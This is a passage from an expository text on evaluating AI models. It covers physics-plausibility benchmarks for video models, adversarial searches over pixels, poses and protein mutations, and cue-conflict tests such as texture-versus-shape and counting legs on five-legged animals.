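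A model that has learned some physics may still score low here, because an object can stay hidden for longer than the model's window lasts. V-JEPA did best with windows of less than three seconds, which are too short for most of the clips. When Bordes and colleagues gave it a longer window on one simple scene, its surprise rose as a ball entered and sped up, but was no higher when the ball failed to reappear. They suggest that the model could not use frames from so far back, so the test may measure memory as well as physics.

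More recently, *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested open video-language models, most with about 8 billion weights. None scored above 50.1% on the main set when asked directly. The best result was 54.5%, from a model that also received written physical rules and descriptions of similar clips. These models are small, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest systems of 2026 can do.

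The averages also don't show how the models fail. InternVL3.5-8B correctly accepted 98.6% of the possible clips but rejected only 1.2% of the impossible ones. It answered "possible" almost every time, which gives about the same 50% average as random guessing. A tester should therefore report accuracy separately for possible and impossible clips, as with the valid and impossible engineering problems described earlier.

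### ImplausiBench and questions that give away the answer

Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model can identify what is wrong with a clip, but their wording can reveal the answer. In an earlier benchmark, Impossible Videos, each question offers one plausible answer and four implausible ones, and the wording leads models toward the implausible ones. In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the benchmark's physics questions to GPT-4o without the videos. It got 51.2% right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

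The researchers' own benchmark, ImplausiBench, has 150 pairs of clips, each with one real clip and one generated clip. To make the generated clip, they gave a video generator the real clip's first frame and a caption, and tried again until the result clearly broke a physical rule. In these clips, objects float, teleport, melt, split, change colour or pass through solids. Both clips in a pair share one question with seven options: three plausible events, three implausible events and "None of the above". The correct option differs between the two clips, so a model that gives the same answer for both gets at least one wrong. The researchers also tested the questions on language models without the videos and rewrote any that the models could answer this way.

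This helped, but GPT-4o still got about 22% right without the videos, compared with 14.3% for guessing. On 150 questions, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so the wording probably still contains some clues.

For the main results, each model explained in its own words whether the events looked real. People then judged whether the explanation was correct, and GPT-4o separately matched it to one of the seven options under strict instructions. The study's "Human" scores come from these graders, not from people taking the test.

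| Model | Impossible clips, human graders | Real clips, human graders | Impossible clips, GPT-4o as grader | Real clips, GPT-4o as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3% | 100% | 29.3% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 84.7% | 21.3% | 64.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 3.3% | 98.7% | 2.7% | 62.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, further training | 34.0% | 45.3% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, further training with TRAVL | 52.7% | 47.3% | 28.7% | 31.3% |

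TRAVL adds a component that tracks each object's path from frame to frame. The last two models were trained on the same extra data, so comparing them is the fairest way to measure the component's effect. Both models lost about half of the original model's accuracy on real clips, but that accuracy had come largely from labeling nearly every clip plausible.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues had models choose an option directly. Qwen3-VL scored 55.0% across both kinds of clip, and 59.7% in the best version with retrieved rules and examples. These scores can't be compared directly with the 2025 results because the scoring method was different. When asked directly, Qwen3-VL still judged only 29% of the impossible clips implausible, while it judged 99% of the real ones plausible.

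A model could separate ImplausiBench's possible clips from its impossible ones by the look of generated video, because all the impossible clips come from generators and all the possible ones from cameras. IntPhys 2 avoids this weakness. The cue would eliminate at least three of the seven options, though it would not identify the particular event. TRAVL's training data pairs real and generated footage in much the same way, using some of the same generators. Generated clips that obey physics would be a good control, but the researchers discarded the ones they happened to produce.

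### Whether surprise follows physics or appearance

As *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) points out, the surprise score assumes that if a model's predictions capture real physics, possible clips should score lower than impossible ones. But prediction error also depends on how much moves, how the scene looks and how good the model is in general. Two studies from November 2026 tested how much these other factors matter.

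In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on four simulated clips in which a ball falls toward either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at that height or keeps falling. Stopping is correct on the platform but impossible over the opening. Across 256 versions of the scene, the model's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped in both cases. The error therefore depended on how the ball moved, regardless of whether anything was there to stop it.

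This may explain part of the earlier pattern. A model that predicts stopping poorly would do well on tests in which an unsupported object fails to fall, even if it ignored the missing support. This weakness would not help when one object falls through another, and solidity is one of the violations on which V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks. It also cannot explain V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys, because that benchmark too uses four matched clips per scene.

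Hristov and colleagues also used separate scenes to choose a cut-off for surprise, then used it to label single clips as possible or impossible. The labels were right 53.9% of the time, averaged over possible and impossible clips. The cut-off wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform and stopped.

Changes that should not matter also affected the score. On videos from another benchmark, Physion++, repeating one still frame usually gave a higher error than the original moving clip, although nothing happens in a still. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error. These results came from a different version of V-JEPA 2, and its encoder processed the whole clip before the model made its predictions, so they may not apply to tests that hide later frames.

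V-JEPA 2 may still contain physical information that the surprise score extracts poorly. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations separated possible from impossible IntPhys 2 clips 57.9% of the time in new scenes, while the same method applied to a pixel predictor performed at chance.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, asked whether the extra error appears at the right place and time. They marked the image patches in which the two clips' objects differ and computed S both over the whole image and over those patches alone. In one pair, S was 0.0691 in the marked patches but −0.0169 overall, so errors elsewhere in the image turned a right answer into a wrong one. In another, S was −0.0318 in the marked patches but 0.000739 overall, so the model was scored as right because of errors unrelated to the violation.

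The two scores disagreed on 43 of the 150 pairs (28.7%). Neither did well. The whole-image score was right on 66 pairs and the marked-patch score on 71. The model was a small V-JEPA early in its training on video from cameras worn by young children, and by the end of training the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs. But a large gap also appeared in a fully trained model that had learned from similar footage. Its accuracy on objects that jump from place to place was about 80% by the usual whole-image score and 54% by the marked-patch score.

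### Requests that a video generator ignores

Video generators have a related problem, because a clip can look natural and still show the wrong physics. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, gave three open generators a first frame and a text prompt describing, for example, how strong gravity should be. A program then tracked the ball in the generated video and fitted the equation for free fall:

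y(t) = y₀ + v₀t − ½ĝt²

Here y is the ball's height, y₀ and v₀ are its starting height and upward speed, and ĝ is the gravity shown in the video. If the generator is correct, ĝ should rise at the same rate as the requested value. To check the method, the researchers applied it to simulated videos from all their test systems, and a one-unit increase in the true value raised the measured value by 1.0001 units.

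The researchers requested five values of gravity that they considered common in ordinary video, from 5 to 15 m/s², and four rarer ones, 1.6, 3, 20 and 25 m/s². They expected that outside the common range a generator would either fall back on one default, such as Earth's gravity, or produce the nearest common value. But even inside the range, the gravity in the videos did not detectably follow the request. In many cases it depended on the random seed, which sets the noise from which a generator starts. With one seed, CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 m/s² for every common value requested, and with another it produced about 7.1 m/s². Both seeds behaved the same way outside the range.

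The output is nearly fixed, so the error grows as the requested value moves outside the range. With the first seed, the gravity in the video is only 5% too low when the request is 12 m/s², which looks like success, but seven times too high when the request is 1.6 m/s². Averaging over seeds is also misleading, because the mean of 11.4 and 7.1 m/s² is about 9.3, close to Earth's gravity, although neither video shows that value.

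Bouncing balls gave a similar result. DynamiCrafter's balls rebounded with almost no loss of energy regardless of the bounciness requested, at least when the motion was clear enough to measure. Rare requests did change the output in one case, a block sliding down a slope. One DynamiCrafter seed gave a friction coefficient of about 4.7 for common requests and 7.6 for rare ones, although no request exceeded 1.

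The program could not fit any motion in many clips, including all those from ten of the 18 combinations of generator and physical quantity. The scenes were simple drawings, unlike most training videos. Newer versions of two of the generators already existed. The seed's influence was clear in five of the eight combinations with enough data to test it.

Khanbayov and Kurban also had a video-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rate the plausibility of 630 of the clips from 1 to 5. Even a perfect rater would miss the main fault, because a ball falling at 11.4 m/s² looks natural and is wrong only relative to the request. But this rater also missed visible faults. Within each generator's clips, the ratings had almost no correlation with how well the motion fitted a physical law. The model gave 5 to a clip in which the moving object dissolved into noise and 1 to a clean fall. A clip can fit the law and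 still be implausible in other ways, and the researchers tried only one rater with one prompt, but these caveats do not easily explain those two ratings. The model's average ratings were low, between 1.3 and 2.2, whereas the models tested on IntPhys 2 tended to call everything possible.

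## Searching for inputs that make a model fail

The tests of binding pockets, storms and bouncing balls each began with a particular suspected fault. A search can also find faults that nobody suspected. The tester decides which input changes to allow and what counts as a failure. A program then tries one changed input after another, usually concentrating on those that come closest to failing. The aircraft study used such a search to find flights for which a network's output broke physical rules. For image classifiers, the expected response is usually simpler, because the label should stay the same.

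### Small changes to every pixel

The best-known searches change every pixel of an image very slightly. The calculation that training uses to adjust the weights can also show how the loss L depends on each pixel, so an attacker can adjust the pixels to raise it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image and ∇L is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

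A simple linear model shows why such tiny changes matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. With ε = 0.1, each input can move the score by only 0.001. But if every input moves in the direction that raises the score, the total change is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.03. With a million inputs, coordinated changes would move the score by 1,000 and random ones by about 1. This helps explain why, in the 2013 experiments, heavy random noise did less damage than much smaller changes found by search.

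*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because many of their operations are nearly linear. With ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, the formula made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people could still read them. Training the same kind of network on such attacks reduced this error rate to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it above 86%, because such noise almost never points in the harmful direction. The linear account is incomplete, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly along the direction of an attack than along a random one.

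Small perturbations still fool models that describe images in words. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents a perturbation that makes a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. The attack needs access only to the component that encodes the image, so the search takes less compute than one through the whole model.

Such a result proves that the output is unstable, but testers can learn little more from it. The perturbation looks like noise, so they cannot tell which feature misled the model, and a camera is very unlikely to record the same pattern by accident.

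### Searching through poses

A failure is easier to interpret if the search changes something physical, such as the angle of an object. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought 3D models of 30 objects relevant to traffic, including a school bus and a fire truck. A renderer, a program that turns a 3D scene into a picture, drew each object in a pose set by three numbers for position and three for rotation. The object's shape and surface stayed the same, and the background was plain grey so that the surroundings gave no clues about what the object was.

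The main target was Inception-v3, a classifier with 1,000 labels. The researchers first checked that it could recognise the rendered objects. In 36 ordinary views of each object it was right 83% of the time, compared with 77% on a standard set of photographs, so the artificial look of the pictures cannot explain the later failures. They then drew poses at random, and for the median object Inception-v3 was right in only 3.09% of them. Brighter or darker lighting made little difference.

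The 97% figure depends heavily on which poses the researchers allowed. They sampled every rotation equally and placed objects anywhere from right in front of the camera to far away. Correct answers were concentrated at short distances, so some of the errors come from objects that look small. Some angles also hide the parts that identify an object, and Alcorn and colleagues call naming an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. The figure does not estimate how often a car's vision system would misclassify a bus. But even starting from poses that the network had recognised, a change in pitch of about 8° was typically enough to produce an error.

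They also tested whether a guided search beats random sampling when the aim is one particular wrong label. The gradient search began with the best of 300 random poses and improved it over 100 steps. The renderer did not supply a gradient, so the program estimated one by drawing the object in two slightly different poses:

∂L/∂w ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h

Here w is one of the pose numbers, h is a small step, and L is now the loss for the wrong label, which the search is meant to lower. This method reached the chosen label in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search. Random search did well partly because there were only six numbers to vary and failures were very common. It would be nearly useless for varying hundreds of thousands of pixels.

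Other models also got wrong most of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9. The rate was 99.9% for the classifier AlexNet and 99.4% for the classifier ResNet-50. It was 75.5% for YOLOv3, a detector that locates objects as well as naming them, on the 13 objects it had labels for. But these rates count any wrong answer, and AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so its 99.9% rate is almost no evidence of a shared weakness. The labels are stronger evidence, because AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of cases and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%, far more often than if each network had picked among 1,000 labels at random.

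Retraining on the failures helped only with the objects used in the retraining. After AlexNet trained on unusual poses of 30 objects, its error on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. Its error on seven objects left out of that training was still 89.2%, so retesting only the original 30 would have made the problem look almost solved.

### Later models in unusual poses

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 newer networks on 17 objects. They kept each object's size fixed and rotated it around one axis at a time. Compared with upright views, accuracy fell by 29.5% on average, from 14.5% for the best network to 45.5% for the worst. The drop is much smaller than the earlier 97% failure rate would suggest, and the narrower range of poses is probably part of the reason. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects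 around all three axes and also changed their size, the drop grew to between 24.5% and 78.2%. For most networks, they could predict this well by multiplying two probabilities:

P(correct when rotated and resized) ≈ P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when resized)

A network can therefore look fairly robust to each change alone and still fail often when they occur together.

The size of the training set mattered more than the type of network. The best performer was trained on about 300 million images and on rotated copies of them. Most of the weaker networks did better when only the object was rotated than when the whole picture was, which suggests that they were using the upright background to name the object. The best networks did better when the whole picture was rotated.

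The drop was even smaller on real photographs. Abbas and Deny used video frames from people walking around everyday objects, and accuracy averaged 5.2% lower than on a comparable set of ordinary photographs. Someone walking around a chair rarely sees it from below or upside down, so these frames contain fewer of the difficult angles.

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, vary widely in how well they recognize rotated objects. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested them by showing a rotated object and asking for a choice between two names, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 97.7% of the time, close to the 98.9% that people achieved without a time limit. GPT-4o scored 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%, while five networks trained only to classify images averaged 67.1%.

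Ollikka and colleagues used another network, EfficientNet, to select the images, and chose nearly half of them because EfficientNet had got them wrong, so these scores are not rates for random poses either. The five classifiers averaged 54.2% on the images EfficientNet had got wrong and 80.0% on those it had recognised. Gemini did about equally well on both groups.

More recent studies mostly test whether models can reason about rotation, which is a different skill from naming a rotated object, such as an overturned bus. *RotBench* (2025) found that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably tell how far a picture had been rotated. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models detected an object's rotation 84.2% of the time but chose the right range of angles only 39.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

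Two other papers test recognition more directly. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tests whether models can recognise a place after the viewpoint has moved by at least 45°. None of 14 open models scored above 31%, where chance is 25%, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75%. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether models can match rotated versions of the same image. The models did best on photographs of real things and worst on abstract symbols, which suggests that they often name what is in each picture and compare the names, a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar symbols.

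### Keeping the search plausible

A search program designed only to make a model fail may produce any input the tester hasn't ruled out, such as an image with no recognizable object or a bus so distorted that the wrong label is reasonable. Testers therefore restrict the search to inputs for which the expected response is still correct.

Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, do this with a score for naturalness. Their program cuts an object out of a photograph, builds a 3D version of it, changes its pose and blends it back into the scene. The search draws a batch of poses and keeps the ten that most weaken a model's match between the picture and its correct label. Of these, it keeps the five that look most natural and centres the next batch on them. The naturalness constraint made the search slightly less damaging, with one model's accuracy averaging 54.0% on the poses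 it found, compared with 48.6% without the constraint. It also raised physical plausibility from 1.39 to 2.57 on a five-point scale, so many of the pictures were probably still somewhat odd.

To check whether the poses themselves caused the errors, Ruan and colleagues arranged 12 real objects in the poses the search had found and filmed them. The classifier was right about all the original photographs, none of the computer-generated pictures, and 51.3% of the filmed images. The poses clearly do cause errors, but fewer than the results on the generated pictures suggest. They attribute the gap mainly to differences in the data and the camera settings, though flaws in the generated pictures may also contribute.

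For proteins, a rule about which mutations to allow can play the same role. Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of AlphaFold*, looked for small mutations that greatly change the structure AlphaFold 2 predicts. Proteins with similar sequences usually have similar structures, so they allowed only changes that keep the sequence similar. They measured similarity with BLOSUM62, a table that gives a high score to pairs of amino acids that often replace each other in related proteins:

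D(S, S′) = Σᵢ [B(sᵢ, sᵢ) − B(sᵢ, s′ᵢ)]

S is the original sequence, S′ is the mutated one, and B is the score in the table. The search could change at most five residues and had to keep D at or below 20. One of their examples replaces the first four residues of a protein:

| Original residue | Replacement | B for no change | B for replacement | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methionine | Phenylalanine | 5 | 0 | 5 |
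| Aspartate | Glycine | 6 | −1 | 7 |
| Leucine | Cysteine | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Phenylalanine | Tyrosine | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 20 |

The program drew random sequences within these limits and kept the one whose predicted structure differed most from the original prediction. For 111 proteins related to COVID-19, the average similarity between the two predictions was only about 34%, where 100% means identical. The RMSD between them ranged from about 1 Å to almost 50 Å. *AF2-Mutation* (2023) also found damaging sequences by changing no more than three residues. It used an evolutionary search like the genetic algorithm in the aircraft study.

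This result is compatible with the finding that AlphaFold keeps a protein's shape even after heavy mutation. Those experiments measured the typical response to many mutations, whereas Alkhouri and colleagues selected the largest response to a few.

It is less clear that the large differences are errors. Nobody measured the structures of the mutants, and a few real proteins do fold differently after a small mutation. A search for extreme responses may find those exceptions. The limit on D also permits some unusual replacements, such as the two pairs with negative scores in the table above, which replace each other less often than chance would predict. A flexible part of a protein may also have no fixed position, so two predictions can place it far apart without either being meaningfully wrong. A tester could reduce this last problem by comparing only the regions that AlphaFold predicts with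 high confidence.

### Failure rates and worst cases

Random sampling estimates a failure rate, while a search looks for a worst case. For a model f,

failure rate = P(f fails on x), with x drawn at random from Q

worst-case claim: f fails on at least one x in A

Q gives the frequency of each input in the sample, and A is the set of inputs the tester permits. The table shows how much the two can differ. OpenCLIP matches pictures to text, and OpenVLA controls a simulated robot arm. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) searched for rotations of objects that would make OpenVLA fail its tasks.

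| Model and test | Failures without changes | Failures after random changes | Failures after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, naming objects (Ruan and colleagues) | 2.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| OpenVLA, completing tasks (Liu and colleagues) | 23.5% | 56.0% | 83.0% |

The 82.0% is the share of photographs for which the pose chosen by the search caused OpenCLIP to make an error, not the share of poses in which it fails. The 37.4% is closer to a failure rate across poses, but only for the range of poses that Ruan and colleagues sampled. To predict how often the model would fail in a warehouse, a tester would need to sample each pose as often as it occurs there.

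OpenVLA's results also depend on what counts as failure. A robot can complete a task with different movements, so the search gave a large bonus for task failure instead of relying only on how much the movements changed. But a cup lying on its side may be harder to pick up as well as harder to recognise, so some of the added failures may come from the physical difficulty of the task.

A single failure found by searching is enough to disprove a claim that a model is always right on a given set of inputs. It is also the relevant evidence when an attacker can choose the input, since the attacker needs only one that works. Claims about how often a model fails, including claims that it rarely does, need random sampling. If 300 independent random inputs produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 1%. A search that finds nothing gives no such limit, because a better search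 might succeed. Alkhouri and colleagues proved that the general problem of finding a damaging mutation within a given distance is NP-complete, so no known efficient method is guaranteed to solve every case.

### Whether the exploited cue is wrong

An overturned school bus is still a school bus, so a model that labels it as something else has made a mistake. Researchers disagree more about small perturbations because Ilyas and colleagues found that attacks can exploit patterns that do help predict the label.

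Buckner also recounts a second experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images from which they had removed those patterns. The networks became harder to attack but less accurate on natural images. If the patterns were just noise, removing them should have had little or no effect on accuracy. On this account, attacks transfer between networks because separately trained networks learn the same useful patterns. The training objective rewards any cue that predicts the label, so a developer can call such a cue wrong only by adding a requirement, for example that the answer depend on things people can see. Meeting that requirement may lower accuracy on the ordinary test.

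Buckner replies that a predictive cue can still be an artefact, a by-product of how a device or program processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light is coming from, but there is no glowing disc in the scene. The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a signal with a sudden jump, it overshoots beside the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there, so it is useful only for finding the location. A tester who accepts Buckner's argument has to state what the model is for before calling its cue wrong.

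Buckner suggests investigating which design choices produce a cue, whether differently built networks also find it, and whether people can use it to control the outcome. For example, AlphaFold may rely on complicated patterns spread along a protein. If chemists could alter such a pattern to make the protein fold in a chosen way, the pattern would be more than an artefact. Agreement between networks is weaker evidence, because networks of every design can learn the same shortcut from the same photographs, such as using grass to recognise cows.

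The linear example supports a third reading, in which attacks reveal local instability. A thousand negligible contributions add up to change the output, and there may be no single important cue. A tester who takes this view would report how small a change can alter the label, without claiming that the network relies on a shortcut. But instability alone does not easily explain why networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on adversarial images classified natural images well.

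The explanation may differ from one pattern to another. Buckner describes Gabriel Goh's distinction between "ensembles", which combine many individually useless cues into a useful one, and "containments", which mix a useful cue with a useless one. An ensemble resembles the linear example, and removing it could reduce accuracy. The network could use the useful part of a containment alone, so a tester has a better case for calling the mixture a wrong cue.

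## Putting the intended cue and the wrong cue in conflict

In a cue-conflict test, the tester builds an input in which the intended cue and a suspected wrong cue point to different answers, such as a cow standing in a desert, and checks which answer the model gives. A search, by contrast, can find an input that makes the model fail without revealing which cue misled it.

When the two cues point to different labels, the tester can use the wrong answers to identify which cue the classifier followed, which a fall in accuracy alone would not reveal. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels recognises 95% of cows on grass but only 60% of cows on sand. The sand may have misled it, but the desert pictures may also be overexposed or show smaller animals. If the wrong answers are spread over dozens of labels, poor picture quality is a reasonable explanation. If nearly all of them are "camel", the classifier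 is probably using the background. The tester should also check how often it calls cows camels on other backgrounds, since the two animals look somewhat alike.

### Measuring which cue the answers follow

An answer to a cue conflict can follow the intended cue, follow the wrong cue or match neither. If W of N answers follow the wrong cue, then

wrong-cue share = W / N

Some studies leave out answers that match neither cue and report W / (W + I), where W is the number of answers that follow the wrong cue and I is the number that follow the intended one. This can hide failures that have some other cause. Suppose one model gives 75 wrong-cue answers and 25 intended ones in 100 trials, while another gives 15 and 5, with 80 answers that match neither. Both score 75%, but the second model follows the wrong cue in only 15% of all trials.

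The wrong-cue share also needs a comparison. A model that answers "four" to every question about legs will follow the wrong cue on every five-legged dog, although it uses nothing in the picture. A counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that are alike except for one deliberately changed feature, provides the comparison. The tester adds only the cue and measures the change in how often the model gives a particular response r:

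Δ = P(r with the cue) − P(r without the cue)

Δ is zero for the model that always answers "four". The response can also be an action, such as running a web search, so Δ can detect a cue that changes an agent's actions without changing its final answer.

### Texture against shape

The best-known cue conflict sets an object's shape against its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) used a program to repaint one picture with the surface patterns of another, producing, for example, a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They showed these pictures to people and to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, shape accounted for about 96% of people's answers and about 22% of those from ResNet-50, a standard network.

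Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the pictures themselves favour texture. The repainting covers the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the shape does. It also carries over colours and small contours, so an answer that seems to be based on texture may be based on one of those instead. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

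Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of tiles and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up an object's overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted 800 photographs into 16 categories. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives the accuracy on the original photographs, then the share of it that remained after each change.

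| | Original accuracy | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95% | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93% | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 94% | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

One study concludes that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and that better training can reduce this reliance considerably.

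The comparison is uneven because, by the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates hard edges between tiles, which may cause errors of their own. A ResNet-50 had already classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so they may suit that network unusually well.

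### What a forced choice can measure

The 2019 and 2025 results can both be right. A network might use texture whenever a picture has any, and shape otherwise. It would then classify by texture whenever the two conflict, but removing the texture would not lower its accuracy, because the shape would still give the right answer.

A forced choice between two cues measures which one the network follows at the strengths the tester gave them. It can't measure how much accuracy the network would lose without that cue, or whether the network also uses a third cue, such as colour. Making the texture fainter or the outline bolder might change the result, so a tester can learn more by varying both strengths to find where the answer switches.

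ResNet-50 may therefore still prefer texture, even though it kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing. It kept only 28% after the fine shuffle, which is stronger evidence against the original conclusion because the imaginary network would have kept all its accuracy as long as the texture survived. The texture inside small tiles is evidently not enough for ResNet-50 to identify most objects, although the artificial edges may account for some of the loss.

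Removing cues one at a time can mislead. If either of two cues is enough for a network to identify an object, removing one doesn't lower accuracy, so a tester who removes each in turn may conclude that the network uses neither. Burgert and colleagues also weakened two cues at once in everyday photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape was left intact, lower when only texture was, and close to zero when only colour was.

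Which cue matters most also depends on the training data. Smoothing the texture hurt ResNet-50's performance much more when it was trained on satellite pictures than when it was trained on everyday photographs. Fields and residential areas differ mainly in surface pattern, so relying on texture is not a mistake when classifying satellite pictures.

### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

A tester can give a model that answers questions about pictures an image that contradicts what is usually true of its subject. A model that recognises a dog and relies on the fact that dogs usually have four legs will answer "four" even if the picture shows five. VLMBias, the benchmark from *Vision Language Models are Biased*, uses this conflict. Besides answering the yes/no questions described earlier, models must count the legs of 91 animals that an image generator had given an extra leg. The benchmark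 also includes altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and grids of shapes in which one cell breaks the pattern.

The five models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy was 17.05% on the altered pictures and only 2.12% on the altered animals. The researchers had recorded the usual answer to each question beforehand, and 75.70% of all answers matched it. Only 7.25% were wrong in some other way. The 17.05% slightly overstates accuracy on altered pictures because the optical illusions include unaltered versions. With only the altered illusions, the average across the seven tasks would be about 13%.

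An extra leg has a weakness as a cue conflict. A model that overlooks one of the five legs will also answer "four", so the wrong answer alone does not separate recall from poor counting. *Vision Language Models are Biased* reports several checks that help to do so:

- Removing the background, which raised accuracy, also cut the share of usual answers from 75.70% to 35.12%, though cropping an animal to its legs may simply have made them easier to count.
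- Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.49 points, although the picture itself stayed the same.
- Moondream-2B, a small model trained to count, got 74.36% of the animals right, so the extra legs are clear enough for a network to find.
- Two of the models took the whole test five times. Their average accuracy varied by less than a point, and they gave their most common answer about 93% of the time, so the errors were not random slips.

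The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones using the output of the image component of LLaVA-OneVision, a small model. The classifier's accuracy was 95.26%, while the full model's was 49.71%, and the full model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The researchers conclude that the model detects the extra leg but that its language component overrides the evidence.

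That conclusion may be too strong. An image generator had added a leg to the five-legged pictures, and the four-legged ones had no such edit, so the simple classifier could have used traces of editing as a shortcut. A version with plain rectangles avoids this problem. The simple classifier told four rectangles from five with 99.42% accuracy, but the full model reached only 65.52%, so it is also poor at counting things that have no usual number.

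A model can also stop following the wrong cue without starting to follow the right one. When o4-mini received labelled examples and was told explicitly that the animal had an unusual number of legs, its share of usual answers fell from 97.25% to 13.04%. Its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%, so nearly four in five answers were wrong in some other way. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%. A high share of wrong-cue answers therefore shows which cue decides the answer, but not whether the model could use the intended one.

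Two later models did not solve the benchmark. Grok-4 scored 17.71% and GPT-5 scored 30.72%. GPT-5 correctly answered 84.72% of the questions about chess pieces but only 4.76% of those about animals.

### Sixteen newer models on CounterCount

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues built a larger set of counterfactual pairs for *CounterCount* (2026). An image generator drew an ordinary picture, such as a parrot with two legs, then changed the number of one part without changing the rest of the scene. The researchers checked each of the 554 pairs by hand. Models chose from four numbers, which always included the true count and the usual one.

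The 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, so a typical individual would probably score somewhat lower. The people had also passed a qualifying test that included altered pictures, so they knew odd counts could occur. But this advantage explains little of the gap, because warning the models that some pictures were altered raised their average only to 53.8%.

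About 77% of the models' errors on altered pictures matched the usual count, compared with the 33% or so expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Alzahrani and colleagues also removed parts from some subjects. If a gecko has lost a leg, the usual count is higher than the true one, so a model cannot reach it by overlooking a leg. Models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. In some cases the models may have treated the missing part as out of view, but poor counting is not a good explanation for these answers.

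The set includes several models from 2026, which the researchers ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the altered pictures, scoring 64.6% and 62.1%. Switching on reasoning in four of the open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of only 3.8 points.

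The researchers also tested what triggers the usual count. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name does not trigger it. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the subject in the picture plays some role. The blur could not hide the subject completely, because a feathered wing still looks like part of a bird.

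### Why the two averages differ

The models averaged 17.05% on VLMBias and 49.5% on CounterCount. Question format explains little of the difference. Most VLMBias questions call for a number without offering options, but when Alzahrani and colleagues used that format on CounterCount, the average was still 46.8%.

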